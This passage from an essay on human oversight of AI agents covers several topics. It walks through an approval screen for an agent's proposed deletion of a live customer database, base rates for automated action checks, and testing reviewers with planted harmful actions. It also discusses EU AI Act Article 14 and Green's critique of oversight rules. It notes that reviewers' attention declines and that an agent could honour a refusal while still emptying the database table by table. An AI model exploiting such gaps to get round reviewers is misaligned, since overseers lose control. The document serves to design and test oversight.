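### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

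A hotline supervisor, a bail judge and a person supervising an AI agent all make the same kind of yes-or-no decision many times a day. Each responds to a signal from a machine and has to notice the rare cases where a mistake would be serious. Findings about attention, defaults, recommendations and the effort of disagreeing therefore have a reasonable chance of applying to people who supervise agents.

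The comparison is also weaker because a hotline decision concerns one report, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and a step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence. Designers therefore have to decide where in the sequence to stop the agent. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which the 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work partway through a task instead of only at the end.

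Agents can also leave reviewers less time to decide. Allegheny's supervisors had minutes for each report, but an agent responding to an attack on a server might need an answer in seconds. People using the consequence display tested by Hossain and colleagues typically took about half a minute to decide, so a reviewer with only ten seconds could not make much use of it.

The most important difference between hotline screening and supervising an agent is what the reviewer knows. Hotline staff often have information that their tool lacks, which helps them override it well. A person supervising an agent often has less information than the agent, which has just read the relevant files, and may have only the agent's description of them. A checkpoint for an agent therefore has to give the reviewer information that doesn't come from the agent.

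One advantage of studying agents is that an engineer can run a proposed command on a copy of the system and see what it does, whereas nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

### Deciding which actions reach a person

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to delete old test databases to cut storage costs. The agent finds one called "customers_old", concludes from the name that nobody needs it, and asks to delete it. The database holds the records of 400,000 customers, the billing software read it four minutes ago, and its latest backup is nine days old. An ordinary prompt would show the delete command and ask the engineer to allow or refuse it.

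If the engineer has to approve every action, this request may arrive among hundreds of routine ones. The shop could instead use an automated check to decide which actions need approval. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the check flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 actions:

correct flags = 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

wrong flags = 0.05 × 999 = about 50

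share of flags that are correct = 0.9 ÷ 50.9 = 1.8%

The engineer gets about 51 flags, of which fewer than one is for a harmful action. The check has a much lower positive predictive value than the first Epic sepsis model had in Michigan (12%), even though the check is more accurate, because harmful actions are much rarer than sepsis. The table shows how different changes would affect the flags.

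| Version of the check | Flags per 1,000 actions checked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 1.8% |
| Catches 99% of harmful actions instead of 90% | 51 | 1.9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions instead of 5% | 5 | 18% |
| Original, used only for a type of action that is harmful 1 time in 20 | 93 | 49% |

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the share of correct flags. Reducing false alarms raises it a lot, and so does concentrating on types of action that are often harmful. The shop could therefore send every permanent deletion of live data to a person, whatever the check's result. If the agent proposes such a deletion only a few times a month, the engineer has time to examine each request properly.

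Some companies already make exceptions for risky types of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article for Anthropic's automated check, describes three. Engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, including some that delete a folder and its contents. An engineer at the business-software company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set the check not to approve messages to other people. These examples show which actions practitioners worry about, but not whether the exceptions prevent harm.

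### An approval screen for the deletion

The table shows one possible design for the shop's checkpoint. Field evidence comes from people doing their real jobs, laboratory evidence comes from simulated decisions, and inference means nobody has tested the choice directly. The field evidence comes from risk scores and hospital alerts, so applying it to agents also requires some inference.

| Choice | Design for the deletion | Support |
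|---|---|---|
| What to escalate | Every permanent deletion of live data | Field evidence for sending fewer prompts, inference for this rule |
| How to express risk | Number of records and age of the backup, with no score | Inference |
| Whether to recommend | No advice to approve | Field and laboratory evidence that advice sways people |
| Default | The database stays if nobody answers | Field evidence that defaults matter, inference for this one |
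| What the reviewer sees first | The original instruction, the exact command and its effect | Laboratory evidence |
| Independent information | Usage and backup records from the database server | Field evidence |
| Cost of refusing | One click and no written reason | Field evidence from interviews |

**Escalation.** Signs of alert fatigue at Johns Hopkins are the field evidence for sending fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline in attention.

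The engineer would learn little from a risk score of 87 or a red label, because the shop has no record of how often deletions with that score cause harm. The engineer can use the number of records and the age of the backup. Laboratory studies show that the wording of a risk can change how cautious people are, but they don't show which wording would work best for an agent's actions.

The agent's request is already a recommendation to approve, and advice swayed both Kentucky's judges and participants in the crisis-hotline experiment. Adding a message such as "this looks safe" would probably make the engineer more likely to approve. If the automated check is reliable enough to follow, the shop could let it block deletions without asking anyone.

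Allegheny's default seemed to influence its supervisors. For the shop, keeping the database is the safer default because the engineer can always delete it later. But if an attacker is copying customer records, the agent may need to act before anyone answers. The shop could let the agent cut off access to the database without approval, since an engineer can easily restore access, but still require approval for deletion.

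As in the consequence display, the engineer would see the original request to delete *test* databases directly above a statement that the command would delete live customer records. People using that display answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw a short description. But it also raised scores on a workload questionnaire from 27 to 43, which is another reason to reserve the detailed screen for a few important actions. The shop could also put the agent's reasons last, so that the engineer sees the facts before reading an argument for deletion. Experiments on forming an opinion before seeing a machine's advice have had mixed results, so this suggestion is mostly inference.

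**Independent information.** Access to the original records helped Allegheny's workers correct wrong scores. If the shop's screen shows only the agent's description, "unused test database", the engineer cannot tell that it is wrong. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built records the agent's commands and their effects without relying on the agent's account. It also marks missing evidence as missing, so a failed search for a backup would appear as "backup status unknown". Approval covers only the exact command on the screen, and the agent has to ask again if it changes the command.

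When Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions without human approval, including actions it had too little evidence to judge, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% in tests with one agent. Independent information may therefore provide some of its benefit without a human reviewer.

In Allegheny, having to write reasons and face monthly reviews made some supervisors reluctant to override the tool. The shop should instead make approving a deletion take more effort than refusing it, for example by having the engineer type the database's name to approve. Suppose a wrong deletion would destroy 1,000 hours of work and a needless refusal would waste ten minutes. Even if a flag has only a 1.8% chance of being correct, approving the deletion carries an expected loss of 18 hours. The engineer should therefore refuse, or at least investigate, even though the flag is almost certainly a false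 alarm.

The screen could also offer a compromise, such as renaming the database and deleting it after 30 days if nothing stops working. The intensive-care doctors studied by Sivaraman and colleagues often improved weak advice by changing part of it. A refusal should cover the outcome as well as the command, because otherwise the agent could obey it and still empty the database one table at a time.

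### Testing the checkpoint with planted actions

The shop can test the screen by planting harmful actions among routine ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. Approving a planted action must not affect the real system. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests a similar test for people who review automated decisions. In these "mystery shopping" exercises, an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that its reviewers make a meaningful contribution.

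Each harmful action should have a harmless twin. For example, the shop could plant a request to delete a database that the billing software uses, and another to delete a similar database that nothing uses and that has a fresh backup. Hossain and colleagues built 36 such pairs to test their monitoring software. Two measures then show how well reviewers distinguish between harmful and harmless actions:

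catch rate = planted harmful actions refused ÷ planted harmful actions shown

wrongful-refusal rate = harmless actions refused ÷ harmless actions shown

The catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful action. If a new screen raises the catch rate from 15% to 30% and the wrongful-refusal rate from 3% to 18%, it may just have made reviewers more suspicious of every action.

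A fair comparison needs a lot of planted cases. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number for each design is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.15 × 0.85) + (0.30 × 0.70)] ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² = about 120

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. At those standards, comparing two screens would take about 240 planted actions in total. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 15% to 20%, would take about 1,800, or 900 per screen.

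These figures assume the results are independent, which is roughly true if each reviewer sees one planted action. If each sees four, a few very careful or careless people can distort the result. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, the shop would need almost twice as many planted actions, about 230 per screen.

The shop should also measure both rates at different points in a session. It would need roughly 100 planted actions at each point to detect a drop as large as the one among Anthropic's testers, from about 17% to 5%. The shop should choose the timing at random, so that people who approve quickly do not see most of the late cases.

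A completely realistic test is hardly possible. If harmful actions make up 1 in 1,000 prompts, planting 120 of them at that rate would take 120,000 prompts. Planting one in every 50 would take only 6,000, but reviewers would get more practice and might become more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate would probably be higher than in normal use.

If an automated check already blocks some actions, the shop should also plant harmful actions that the check misses, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of those.

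### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider, the company that develops such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. Those responsible for oversight must be able to:

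- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

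These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, set new starting dates:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The delays are 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The reason given in the amending law is that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were not ready. High-risk systems in use before the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

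Article 14 would probably not cover the online shop's agent, because deleting old databases is not in itself a high-risk use. It probably would cover an agent that ranked job applicants.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the requirement about automation bias is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to put a warning in the manual, and argue that the law should require measures that work. The shop's engineer, for example, could not learn from such a warning whether this particular database was in use.

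Responsibility is also split between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, to enable awareness of automation bias. The deployer controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect that bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read to include a duty to address the bias too.

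A regulator would find it hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. An engineer who approves a bad deletion may have trusted the agent too much, or may have checked carefully but misread the backup date. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention, such as decisions made too quickly. Results from planted actions would provide stronger evidence because they cover many decisions with known answers.

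The law mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this may give providers an incentive to encourage people to overrule the system too often. Measuring wrongful refusals would reveal this problem.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether a stop button exists and whether staff were trained on automation bias. This is cheap, but a checkpoint could pass even if reviewers approved every harmful action. Alternatively, researchers could observe whether overseers notice and override bad outputs. That gives evidence about performance but takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest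 combining the two, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

Planted tests work best when people agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the threshold. But the difference is only one person, and an overseer could reasonably judge the process fair. A planted test that counted that judgment as a missed error would measure whether the overseer agrees with the provider's rule.

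### Green's objection and the replies

Oversight rules could do harm if people cannot correct the tools they oversee, because the rules may make a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green, who also ran the prediction experiments with Chen, concludes that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.

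One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a tool that may not change any decision has no purpose, and if it does change decisions, the court's concerns about its errors still apply.

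Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the people who choose a tool to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had previously acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the online shop's database disappeared, managers could likewise blame the engineer who clicked "allow", even though the managers had chosen the screen and given the agent permission to delete live data.

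One reply is that oversight sometimes works and that regulators should require proof that it does. An article in The Parliament Magazine, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, makes this case and mentions child-welfare staff who corrected wrong advice. Green accepts that Allegheny's workers caught many errors but sees them as an exception. The later Colorado trial strengthens the reply, because teams with access to a score made better decisions than teams without it. But that tool was working as intended, so the trial does not show that people can make a bad tool safe.

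Others accept much of the criticism but want to change oversight instead of abandoning it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight may be only an illusion of control, and recommends stress tests and controls built into the organisation instead of approval after the fact. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to avoid accountability (EDPS, 2025). Its later checklist calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high (EDPS, 2026).

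Green does not want to remove people from decisions. Green proposes that a government agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could then use the algorithm only if the public reviewed that explanation and approved it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

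A company could apply the same principle to an agent without a public review. If planted tests showed that engineers caught only 15% of harmful deletions, the company could not reasonably treat their approval as its main safeguard. It could instead remove the agent's permission to delete live data and let it only mark databases for later removal. The agent would be slightly less useful, but one careless approval could no longer destroy the customer records.

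Some uses of a tool may be wrong even when the tool is accurate and its overseers are careful, so better testing answers only part of Green's objection. Green gives the example of facial recognition that expands police surveillance. A high catch rate could make such a system harder to oppose, because officials could cite it as proof that the safeguards work.
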